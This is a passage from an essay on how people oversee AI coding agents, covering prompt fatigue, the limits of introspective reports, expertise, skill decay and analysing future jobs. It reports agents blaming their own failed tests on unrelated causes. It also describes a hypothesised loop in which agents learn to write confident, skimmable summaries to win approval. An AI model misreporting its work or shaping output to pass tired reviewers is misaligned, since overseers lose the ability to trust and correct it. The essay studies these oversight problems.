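These experiments show that people often fail without overload, but not that overload is rare, because none of them varied the number of agents per person. Evidence of overload comes mostly from developers' reports about their work.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. In the survey, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Some of the demands correlated with approving code that developers did not fully understand. But 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, and a task can be demanding without taking more time than the overseer has.

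The survey also contains evidence of something closer to habit. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so people who find time to read code may still click through prompts. One participant interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated prompts, and another sometimes turned the prompts off straight away.

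Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use does not seem to explain it.

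*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Overload had led these users to stop reviewing, so an engineer who measured their workload afterwards would find almost none.

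In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. This is a clearer case of missing evidence than the programming experiment, because even an expert could not judge the request from the prompt alone.

People report the problems they notice, so these counts do not show how common each kind of breakdown is. Most controlled studies, meanwhile, use artificial checking tasks, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They add that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems at work.

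### Which position would have expected these results?

The table gives a rough judgement of what each position would have led someone to expect.

| Result | Interviewing experts | Measuring errors | Calculating workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers approve a visibly dangerous command | Not expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Programmers miss silent defects | Expected | Partly expected | Not expected |
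| People are confident when they miss faults | Not expected | Expected | No view |
| People miss more faults when faults are rare | Not expected | Unclear | Not expected |
| Users switch off frequent prompts | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

An analyst using cognitive task analysis would look for steps where a cue is hidden, the person lacks knowledge, or the person must make two judgements at once. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test had none of these problems, provided that the testers understood it, so the analyst would have marked the step as likely to go well. The analyst would have been better at predicting that people would miss silent defects, because an experienced programmer could have named the case to test and explained why a beginner would not think of it.

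Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases school have often found that people pay too little attention to how common something is. The low-prevalence effect doesn't fit this pattern, because people who search for rare targets adjust so strongly to their rarity that they miss them. The school's method would still reveal the effect if the experimenters planted faults as rarely as they occur in real work. An experiment with faults in half of the tasks would make overseers look much better than they are.

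The results in the table seem to support measuring errors, but partly because most of them come from experiments that planted errors. Studies that gave each person ten agents would probably have produced more of the results that workload modellers expected.

More importantly, these explanations were fitted to known results, which is much easier than prediction. No one from the three positions wrote down in advance which steps would fail in these studies. With the results known, a workload modeller could call 50 prompts in a session a form of overload, and an interviewer could argue that any experienced developer would have admitted to clicking through prompts.

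The programming experiment shows how hard that would have been. Dissanayake and colleagues designed the six silent defects themselves and tested the tasks on other people first. They still did not foresee that participants would fix the ignored refunds in 75% of tasks but a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in only 8%.

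## Can people say what guides their judgement?

An interviewer who wants to know whether overseers click through prompts can simply ask them. But the answers will only help if people know what guides their judgement and can put it into words. Critics of interviews doubt this, and their argument is short:

1. People can't observe the causes of their judgements.
2. Interviewers ask people for the causes of their judgements.
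3. Interviewers therefore collect plausible stories, which may have little to do with how people really judge.

If the critics are right, an analyst who uses such interviews to fill in a table of cognitive demands will predict failures from cues that experts may not use.

### Stockings and detergents

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case that people can't observe the causes of their judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by at a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked about it directly.

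In another experiment, students memorised word pairs and then named an example from each of several categories, such as detergents. Some of the pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer, such as "ocean" and "moon" for the detergent Tide. These pairs raised the share of intended answers from 10% to 20%, but students hardly ever gave them as a reason. Instead they said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

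Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement mostly by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. They expected an explanation to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and also sounds like a sensible reason. A spongy roof meets both conditions, so a fire commander who gives it as the reason for ordering a crew off is probably right. But a developer who approved the faulty merge out of habit, after sixty harmless requests in a row, is more likely to say that it looked fine, because the earlier requests don't sound like a sensible reason for approving it.

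Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of the 1977 paper mixed, because people constantly cited it but nobody had continued its experiments. In their own method, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers secretly swap the photographs. Most people don't notice, and go on to explain why they preferred a face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues found very few differences between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices, so a fluent, sensible explanation is weak evidence of how someone decided.

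Experience may even make such explanations less honest. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price influenced them as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

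These experiments show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are wrong in ordinary work. The researchers looked for influences that participants would overlook or think irrelevant, whereas most of an expert's cues have an obvious bearing on the outcome. Critics have also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't observe. A reanalysis of a related experiment by Nisbett and Bellows found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. I think the first premise is true of some judgements but too strong as a general rule.

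### Thoughts during the task and explanations afterwards

In 1980, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that inaccurate reports come from asking people about information they never paid attention to. The people in the shop probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had nothing to remember and had to infer an answer.

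On this account, people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. Their reports are most trustworthy when they speak their thoughts aloud during a task without trying to explain them. Reports given immediately afterwards are less complete, and general explanations given much later are the least trustworthy.

Suppose the web shop's developer stops the merge. While thinking aloud, the developer might say, "Four thousand, that's a lot, where's the log?" Asked a week later, the developer might say, "I always compare the count with my own estimate." The first remark is good evidence that the count caught the developer's attention, but the second is a theory about the developer's habits and may be false.

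*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports given during a decision contained more separate statements than reports given afterwards, and revealed more about the steps people took to reach their choice. However, thinking aloud tends to slow people down, and in some tasks it changes how accurate they are.

Fire commanders can hardly give a running commentary during a fire, which is one reason to interview them later. Overseers of coding agents work at a screen, so they can think aloud while an analyst listens. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did this while using an AI agent to complete a company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts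 and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. The researchers could compare what people said with the quality of their work, which is often not possible in an interview about a past incident.

Asking overseers to think aloud would be a poor way to study habituation. An overseer who approves prompts without reading them has few thoughts to report, and being asked to talk would probably make them start reading.

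### What experts leave out

Experts can also describe their work accurately but leave out much of it. Richard Clark, an educational psychologist who promotes cognitive task analysis, estimated in 2009 that when experts describe their work, they omit about 70% of what they do. Sullivan and colleagues (2007) compared what surgeons said while teaching a procedure with a list of its 26 steps. The surgeons stated between 46% and 61% of the steps, so even the most complete account left out about ten.

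The gaps come from practice. A beginner has to think about every step and could describe each one. After hundreds of repetitions the steps run together, and the expert no longer attends to them separately. An experienced driver changes gear while talking to a passenger and may not remember doing it. Ericsson and Simon argue that experts can't report such steps because they weren't paying attention to them. The most skilled person may therefore be the worst at describing the parts of the job that a newcomer most needs to learn.

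These omissions cause analysts to miss some of the failures they are trying to predict. Suppose an experienced database administrator always glances at the number of affected records before running a command on live data, but does it so automatically that they don't mention it. The analyst won't list the number as a cue, and will therefore predict that the developer can cope with a request that doesn't show it.

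Supporters of cognitive task analysis cite these figures in its favour, because they cover only what experts mention unprompted, and a trained interviewer should draw out more. Interviewing several experts also helps, and Militello and colleagues recommend three to five. If each expert mentioned a random 30% of the steps, three experts would together mention 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of them, and five would mention 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

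But experts with similar practice will have made many of the same steps automatic, so their omissions will overlap. If all five left out the same 70% of steps, the last four interviews would add nothing. Researchers may not notice, because they need a complete list of steps to count omissions, and a list built from interviews won't include a step that every expert left out. Watching the work, or a recording of it, is a better way to find such steps, at least when they involve something visible.

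### Asking about cues instead of reasons

Klein agrees with the critics about explanations, and Kahneman and Klein cite Nisbett and Wilson on this point. He defends the critical decision method by arguing that it relies on what experts saw and knew during an incident, not on their theories about why they decided as they did.

Cognitive task analysis can produce useful information even from an expert whose explanation of their own judgement is wrong. A fire captain attributed his escape from a burning house to a "sixth sense". That explanation is useless to an analyst, but his description of the hot, quiet room was enough for Klein and colleagues to suggest a cue he might have responded to.

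This answers much of the second premise, but the analyst is still judging what plausibly caused a decision. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour with the same theories outside observers use, so an explanation is not true just because an analyst inferred it. The captain may have been responding to something he never mentioned, such as a movement in the floor.

Combining several experts' accounts removes errors that only one expert makes, but does little about errors they share. An analyst who interviewed ten of the estate agents would have heard from most that the asking price had no influence, and might have taken their agreement as confirmation. Neonatal nurses at two hospitals agreed on the signs of infection, which makes it unlikely that one nurse invented them, but nurses with similar training could share a mistaken belief. Patient records would be a stronger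 check, because they could show whether the signs appeared before the positive blood tests.

The defence is weakest against errors of memory. An interviewer who goes through an incident several times can notice contradictions, fill gaps and compare the timeline with a record of radio calls. But radio records show when the captain ordered the crew out, not how quiet the room seemed. People who know how an event ended also tend to overestimate how clear the warnings were, so the captain may have remembered the room as stranger than it had seemed before the floor collapsed. When an interview takes place weeks or years later, the contents of short-term memory are gone, and retelling the story may only make a mistaken detail feel more certain.

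An analyst studying overseers of AI agents can avoid some of this. The agent's log preserves the exact request, so the analyst can show it to the overseer the same afternoon and ask what they looked at.

### Analysts who followed their agent

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested whether experts' accounts reveal how much an AI agent has influenced them. Fifty analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end it. They made four decisions about method, each between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made an honest case for it.

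The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, reports that when the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched sides 60% of the time.

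Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly. But when they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This result resembles that of the stocking experiment, but here the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, not to describe how they had made them. Someone who justifies a method to a client normally explains its merits and doesn't say who suggested it. If the agent's arguments persuaded the analysts, repeating those arguments was a fairly accurate account of why they chose as they did. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

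Questions about events might have revealed more. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An interviewer could have learned both facts by asking "What other options did you consider?" and "When did you first hear of this one?", without asking anyone to judge the agent's influence. Nobody has tested whether the analysts would have answered accurately, but they did remember their decisions well.

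The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers had told the agent to favour one option, everyone did the same task with artificial data, and the analysts were new to farming. Almost a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and the study is better evidence about how people explain their choices than about their ability to catch faults. A cognitive task analyst who relied on the written justifications would have concluded that the participants had chosen their methods on the merits, and would have had little reason to predict that a different agent would change their choices.

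### What overseers say about their own lapses

Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of AI to recall times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. Eight were students and four were working professionals, so they were everyday users rather than appointed overseers.

Some people were aware of their own behaviour. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another checked the system's work at first but stopped checking once it seemed to be doing a good job. A third rarely looked at what an agent was doing unless something wasn't working. These answers would have been useful for predicting failures, because they suggest that people will miss faults that cause no visible trouble. The 36 programmers in the experiment did miss most faults of this kind.

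Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said that when they were really busy, they might not notice they were working mindlessly. Another said an AI system had cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more.

In the experiment, asking programmers how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. When they rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. Sixteen programmers caught one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. Overseers may therefore be able to say roughly how much they checked, even if they can't say whether it was enough.

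Interviews straight after the experiment also produced at least one cue of the kind cognitive task analysts look for. One programmer noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this separately and found that the code failed. Another assumed the code was correct because all the checks passed. A table of cognitive demands could list the first programmer's question, "What has this check not covered?", as the expert strategy and the second programmer's assumption as the common error.

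Computer records can't replace such accounts. Dissanayake and colleagues collected 21 measures of keyboard and cursor use, and tracked people's eye movements and heartbeats. Eye movements and heartbeats did not reliably distinguish the defects people fixed from those they missed. The clearest difference in the keyboard data was that people spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a defect and 43% when they did not. They may have spent the extra time reading or thinking. But someone who isn't typing may also have stopped working. One of the 12 interviewees scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background, and a keystroke log would record no typing in either case.

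An interviewer can ask about that silence only if they have a reason to pick that afternoon. The interviewee with the invented article had a case to describe because the article turned out not to exist. If none of the couples in the web shop's database ever complains, the developer will remember the merge as a success and won't mention it when an interviewer asks for a difficult case.

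## Can overseers of agents become experts?

A developer who remembers the faulty merge as a success has learned that merging accounts by email address is safe. More experience of this kind would make the developer more confident but no better at oversight. Fire commanders often find out within minutes whether they read a building correctly, but an overseer may never get such feedback after reading a script. This is a problem for cognitive task analysis, because the interviewer needs skilled overseers to learn what they notice.

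### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Despite their different views of experts, Kahneman and Klein agree that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions:

- They work in a valid environment, a setting in which observable cues reliably go with particular outcomes.
- They have had enough practice, with feedback that is quick and unequivocal.

Both conditions follow from the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has stored in memory. Intuition therefore requires reliable cues to recognise and practice to build up the memories they bring back.

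A valid environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but good bets win more often than bad ones, so players can learn to make them. But a trader can practise for decades without learning to pick shares, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, its price would already have risen. In other cases the cues may exist but nobody has had the chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding.

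Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different jobs. Those who found flawed judgement had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, and those who found skill had looked at fields such as physics. His review found expertise in groups including livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The jobs where experts did well tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and things to judge that stayed the same, such as grain samples. A finished script also stays the same while an overseer checks it, whereas a running agent keeps changing.

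Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking how much customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm in most professions. An analyst should therefore ask which of an overseer's judgements are skilled, rather than whether the overseer is an expert. The web shop's developer might be excellent at spotting slow database queries but very poor at noticing privacy leaks.

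Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Hogarth contrasts wicked environments with "kind" ones. The blog post *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes the example of a meteorologist, who gets accurate and timely feedback on her forecasts.

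### Are there reliable cues?

Some cues in an agent's work are reliable. A command that deletes files outside the project folder is worth checking whichever agent wrote it, and so is a merge of 4,000 accounts when the developer expected 300.

Some signals from agents only look reliable. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on building features in stages, and found that an agent passing its own tests did little to predict whether its code would pass hidden tests. The agent's final tests failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these (87%) the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older problem. Agents gave this kind of explanation so often that an overseer can learn little from it.

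Even a good warning sign is hard to use when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose an overseer handles 13,200 requests a year (60 a day for 220 working days) and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, or about 13 a year. If a warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of safe ones, the overseer will see it in about 12 dangerous requests and 660 safe ones each year. An overseer who stops the agent whenever the sign appears will be right less than 2% of the time, and will probably learn to ignore the sign.

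Agents also change faster than fires do. An overseer who has learned that one model tends to invent file names may find that the next version makes a different mistake instead. Interfaces change too. When Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, many users began to see fewer requests, and different ones from those they had practised on. Knowledge about the work itself, such as the fact that some couples share an email address, lasts longer because it doesn't depend on which model writes the script.

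### How overseers find out that they were wrong

Overseers get good feedback on some faults but not others. If the agent's code crashes or fails a test, the developer knows within minutes and can connect the failure to what they approved. But if the agent puts customer data where outsiders can read it, the developer may hear about it months later from a journalist, or not at all. Overseers learn even less from refusing a command, because nobody sees what it would have done.

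*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) gives some idea of how many defects stay hidden when an agent finishes its work. It tested 11 models on real changes from 35 open-source projects. On average, the agents completed 61% of the stated tasks but dealt with only 15% of the defects that the task description didn't mention and that maintainers later found. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had done the stated task would have missed many of the rest. The true number of hidden defects is higher still, because the test could not include any that maintainers never found.

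The faults that come to light may also be an unrepresentative sample. According to *PROBE* (2026), maintainers tend to fix bugs that cause observable failures or make software behave differently from its description, whereas agents looking for bugs more often find logical errors that make results subtly wrong. Maintainers may have more important work than fixing minor errors. But if they mostly learn about visible failures, they will get better at preventing those and have little chance to improve at spotting silent defects.

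Like the typhoid doctor, an overseer can even cause the failures they expect. For example, an overseer who distrusts an agent might keep interrupting it. If the interruptions leave half-edited files that make the agent's next steps fail, the overseer might conclude that the distrust was justified.

### Programming skill and experience with agents

If people got better at overseeing agents with practice, frequent users should catch more faults. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who rated themselves more proficient in Python fixed more silent defects (a correlation of 0.34, p = 0.041). Those with more experience of AI agents did not fix detectably more or fewer. We would expect this if programming gives people clear feedback and ordinary agent use does not.

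The sample is too small to show much more than that. With 36 people, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.60, so the benefit of programming skill could be large or close to nothing. The comparison between beginners and advanced programmers includes only 13 people. And if experience with agents had a true correlation of 0.3 with catching defects, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. The result gives reason to doubt that heavy users of agents are experts at overseeing them, but it does not show that experience is useless.

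### Does oversight erode the skills it needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is more pessimistic. It accepts that overseers need knowledge of the work, awareness of what the agent is doing and the habit of questioning it. But it argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people keep these abilities by using them and an agent takes over most of the chances to do so. Overseers therefore become less able to step in as the agent does more.

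The position paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, agents could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The signs that once distinguished good work from bad would then become less reliable, and the overseers' own carelessness would have made the environment less valid. The paper reports no new experiment, and nobody has yet shown that the loop occurs.

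The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stepped in when something went wrong. An experienced operator could move a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a novice made it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. This operator also takes over only when something is already wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

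She made a similar point about knowledge. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. The first automated plants worked well partly because former manual operators were monitoring them. She reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If the same is true of AI agents, today's best overseers are people who learned to program without them, and analysts who want to interview these people should do so soon.

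*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates that people lose half of their initial gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months without using a skill, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. This supports Bainbridge's claim about manual skills. It applies only indirectly to oversight, because the meta-analysis covers skills that involve movement, and because developers who still read code every week are still using the relevant skill, unlike those who approve an agent's work without reading it.

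Studies of people who use AI provide more direct evidence, but most of it concerns learners or very short periods.

The best-known exception involves doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, as described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026)). Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. A real loss of skill would probably have lowered that number too. The study is a reason to look for skill loss among experts, but it is only weak evidence that these doctors lost skill.

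Randomised experiments avoid this problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those given the chatbot solved 71% of the last three problems and the others solved 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints. But these gaps may not reflect lost skill, since people are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and some may have lost patience when the chatbot was removed.

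Studies of programmers come closer to oversight. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin on unfamiliar coding tasks. AI help lowered scores on a later skills test by 17%, and people who delegated everything lost the most. In another study, by Sankaranarayanan, 77% of those who had used AI without restrictions failed when they later had to maintain code without it, compared with 39% of those who had used it with structured support. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a 2024 study that detected no later loss of skill, and cautions that short-term declines do not establish a lasting one.

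There is better evidence that AI help can prevent people from acquiring a skill than that it makes experts lose one. For oversight, this suggests that people who start their careers supervising agents are most at risk. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes Anthropic's similar warning that junior engineers may never develop the skills needed to check AI-written code.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will get worse.

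### Experts from other fields

Overseers can learn some of the cues they need from earlier work in their field. An accountant who checks an agent's bookkeeping has already spent years finding out which entries cause trouble at the end of the month, and an engineer knows what load a beam of a given size can carry. These cues remain valid when a company releases a new model.

How far this helps depends on the judgement the overseer has to make. *Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990) suggests that earlier studies of auditors' experience gave mixed results partly because they ignored what knowledge each task required and when auditors normally acquire it. An accountant may quickly see that an agent has entered a payment twice, but have no practice at recognising an invoice that the agent has made up. Mitchell and colleagues likewise note that experts rely too much on AI when they work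 slightly outside their field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in a programming language that is new to them.

Experts also learned their cues from mistakes made by people. A junior accountant who does not understand a transaction will often describe it vaguely, so a supervisor can learn to treat vagueness as a warning. But an agent may describe a wrong entry as fluently as a right one. A cue that had worked for years could then mislead the supervisor, who would have no reason to notice.

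### Practice on planted faults

An organisation could provide the missing feedback by planting faults in an agent's work and telling overseers straight afterwards whether they caught them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted faults, which they call canaries, mainly to detect when an overseer's judgement is getting worse. Planted faults would also give overseers practice. With one each working day, the overseer in the earlier example would get clear feedback 220 times a year, in addition to seeing 13 dangerous requests from which they might learn nothing.

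There is a little evidence that feedback of this kind works, since the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more silent defects after seeing their results halfway through. But every participant saw their results, so practice alone could explain the improvement. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", and that suspicion may not last in a job. Seeing their results also did little to correct participants' overconfidence, as their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

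Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing how often a computer fails, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work. An organisation could reduce this problem by revealing each planted fault immediately, so that overseers don't blame the agent for it. A harder problem, which she also raised, is that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. An overseer who has practised on a hundred planted deletions may still approve the merge, unless the training has taught them to ask what the agent is assuming about the customers.

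### Which overseers are worth interviewing?

The table applies the two conditions to some typical oversight jobs. The ratings are rough judgements because nobody has measured how valid these environments are.

| Job | Are there reliable cues? | Is there quick, clear feedback? | Experts to interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code for a system the reviewer helped to build | Yes, for many faults | Yes for crashes and failed tests, rarely for silent defects | Experienced programmers |
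| Checking an agent's bookkeeping | Yes for totals and duplicates, less so for invented invoices | Often, when the accounts have to balance | Accountants, on the entries they know |
| Approving single commands all day | For some commands, but danger is rare | Hardly ever | Few, unless the organisation plants faults |
| Preventing data leaks | Only if the screen shows who can read the data | Months later or never | People who investigate leaks, rather than those who approve requests |

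Job titles and years of service are a poor way to choose which overseers to interview. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) defines expertise partly by superior performance that a person can reproduce. An analyst could apply this standard by testing 20 overseers on the same planted faults, then interviewing those who catch the most to learn what they notice.

Most of the experts in the table learned their skills by doing the work themselves. A database administrator who has merged customer accounts by hand for ten years could tell an interviewer that two accounts with the same email address may belong to a couple. If her employer has never used an agent, she could say much less about reviewing an agent's sixtieth approval request of the afternoon.

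## Can a job be analysed before it exists?

An employer that already uses agents can study the people who review the agents' work. But an analyst who wants to predict failures before launch has to study a job that nobody has done yet. Interviews with people who do the work today may not help much, because the new system will change that work.

Researchers call this the envisioned world problem. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, trace it to the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker. Woods and Dekker asked how studies of present work can guide the design of a new system if the system will transform the work, what it means to be an expert, and "the paths to failure". Suppose an accounts clerk's most common mistake is to type the wrong amount. An agent that copies amounts correctly will remove this mistake, but may introduce others that no clerk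 would make. An analyst who relied on a list of clerks' mistakes would still predict mistyped amounts and would miss any new mistakes the agent makes.

Plans for a new system are also a poor guide to the job. Woods and Dekker noted that different people imagine the future work differently and leave much of it vague. Their ideas may also contradict research on earlier systems. Advocates tend to be too confident that a system will have the effects they predict and no others. When hospitals introduced electronic medical records, for example, data entry took longer and the computer got in the way of doctors' conversations with patients.

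### Air traffic control by exception

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own course, altitude and speed, and giving them more responsibility for keeping a safe distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong. A company that lets AI agents run and asks a person to handle the exceptions has a similar plan.

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods set out what the controller's job would involve in an air traffic system that did not yet exist. They used "future incidents", which are invented failures or near misses that could happen under the proposed rules. They chose events that can happen under any system, such as radio failures, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure. The pilots, controllers and other specialists who helped design the incidents did not take part in the exercises.

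The participants were an airline dispatcher, a pilot and four controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. They learned the new rules from fake pages of a future handbook for controllers, then solved each incident together by sketching on still pictures of a radar screen. The researchers set no strict time limit because they wanted the group to consider as many possible developments as it could.

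In one incident, an aircraft loses radio contact near the crossing point of two streams of traffic. It has just reported starting a climb, and its altitude readings may be wrong. Nobody knows how high it is, or whether the pilot will land at the nearest suitable airport or carry on to the airline's home base. The participants considered four responses:

- They could take control of all the incoming aircraft, but one participant said this would be "a mad scramble".
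- They could ask all pilots to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller would get too many messages.
- They could take control of only the aircraft at the front, but they would not know what the ones behind would do, and might steer aircraft into each other's way.
- They could warn everyone about the silent aircraft, but they could not say where it was going.

They did not agree on any of these. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own displays.

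Air traffic controllers who intervene early do not know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them with little justification. If they wait for better evidence, they have little time left to act on it. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. An automatic alarm does not solve it, because the alarm will usually go off too early or too late. Claude Code's automated check has a similar weakness, because it returns decisions to the developer only after repeated blocks, when the task may already be going badly.

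They also distinguish an anomaly, which is a disturbance in the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that the people or machines in charge are not handling the disturbance well. This helps explain why oversight of agents is hard. A failed test is an anomaly, but the agent may fix the problem without help. The overseer has to judge whether it will, and an alarm triggered by failed tests doesn't show that.

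The exercise exposed a weakness in the plan years before anyone could have tested it on real traffic. "Wait for enough evidence and then intervene" is harder to do than it sounds. The other incidents in the series showed the same conflict between acting early and acting late.

However, the researchers told the participants about the radio failure at the start, so the exercise could not show whether a controller with little to do would have noticed it. The participants also discussed everything together, so their views are closer to one observation than to six. Dekker and Woods say that no amount of training or experience can remove the dilemma, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from people who had only just learned the rules.

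### Interviewing people in similar jobs

An analyst can interview people whose present work shares some of the difficulties of the planned job. In a report on future automation in European air traffic control, EATM (2004) used interviews with 30 staff at three control centres to learn how people deal with system disturbances. Before a company introduces agents that pay invoices, an analyst could interview accounts clerks, who know what a fraudulent invoice looks like. The analyst could also interview managers who approve an outside contractor's work, since they are used to judging work they did not see done.

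Miller and Feigh argue that the constraints on present work will usually apply to future work too, which is a reason to expect some of this knowledge to carry over. They say designers should start with these constraints, before choosing any technology. Their example is human spaceflight, where a message from Earth takes at least four minutes to reach Mars, whatever software the crew uses. Similarly, a company should not pay for goods that never arrived, whether a clerk or an agent prepares the payment. Miller and Feigh identify constraints through cognitive work analysis, a method related to cognitive task analysis. Elix and Naikar, in *Designing safe and effective future systems*, also recommend cognitive work analysis for systems that do not exist yet.

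These interviews are much less useful for finding mistakes that only an agent would make, since experts learned their cues from people's mistakes. The analyst must also decide which existing jobs are similar enough to the new one, and this requires some idea of what will be difficult in it.

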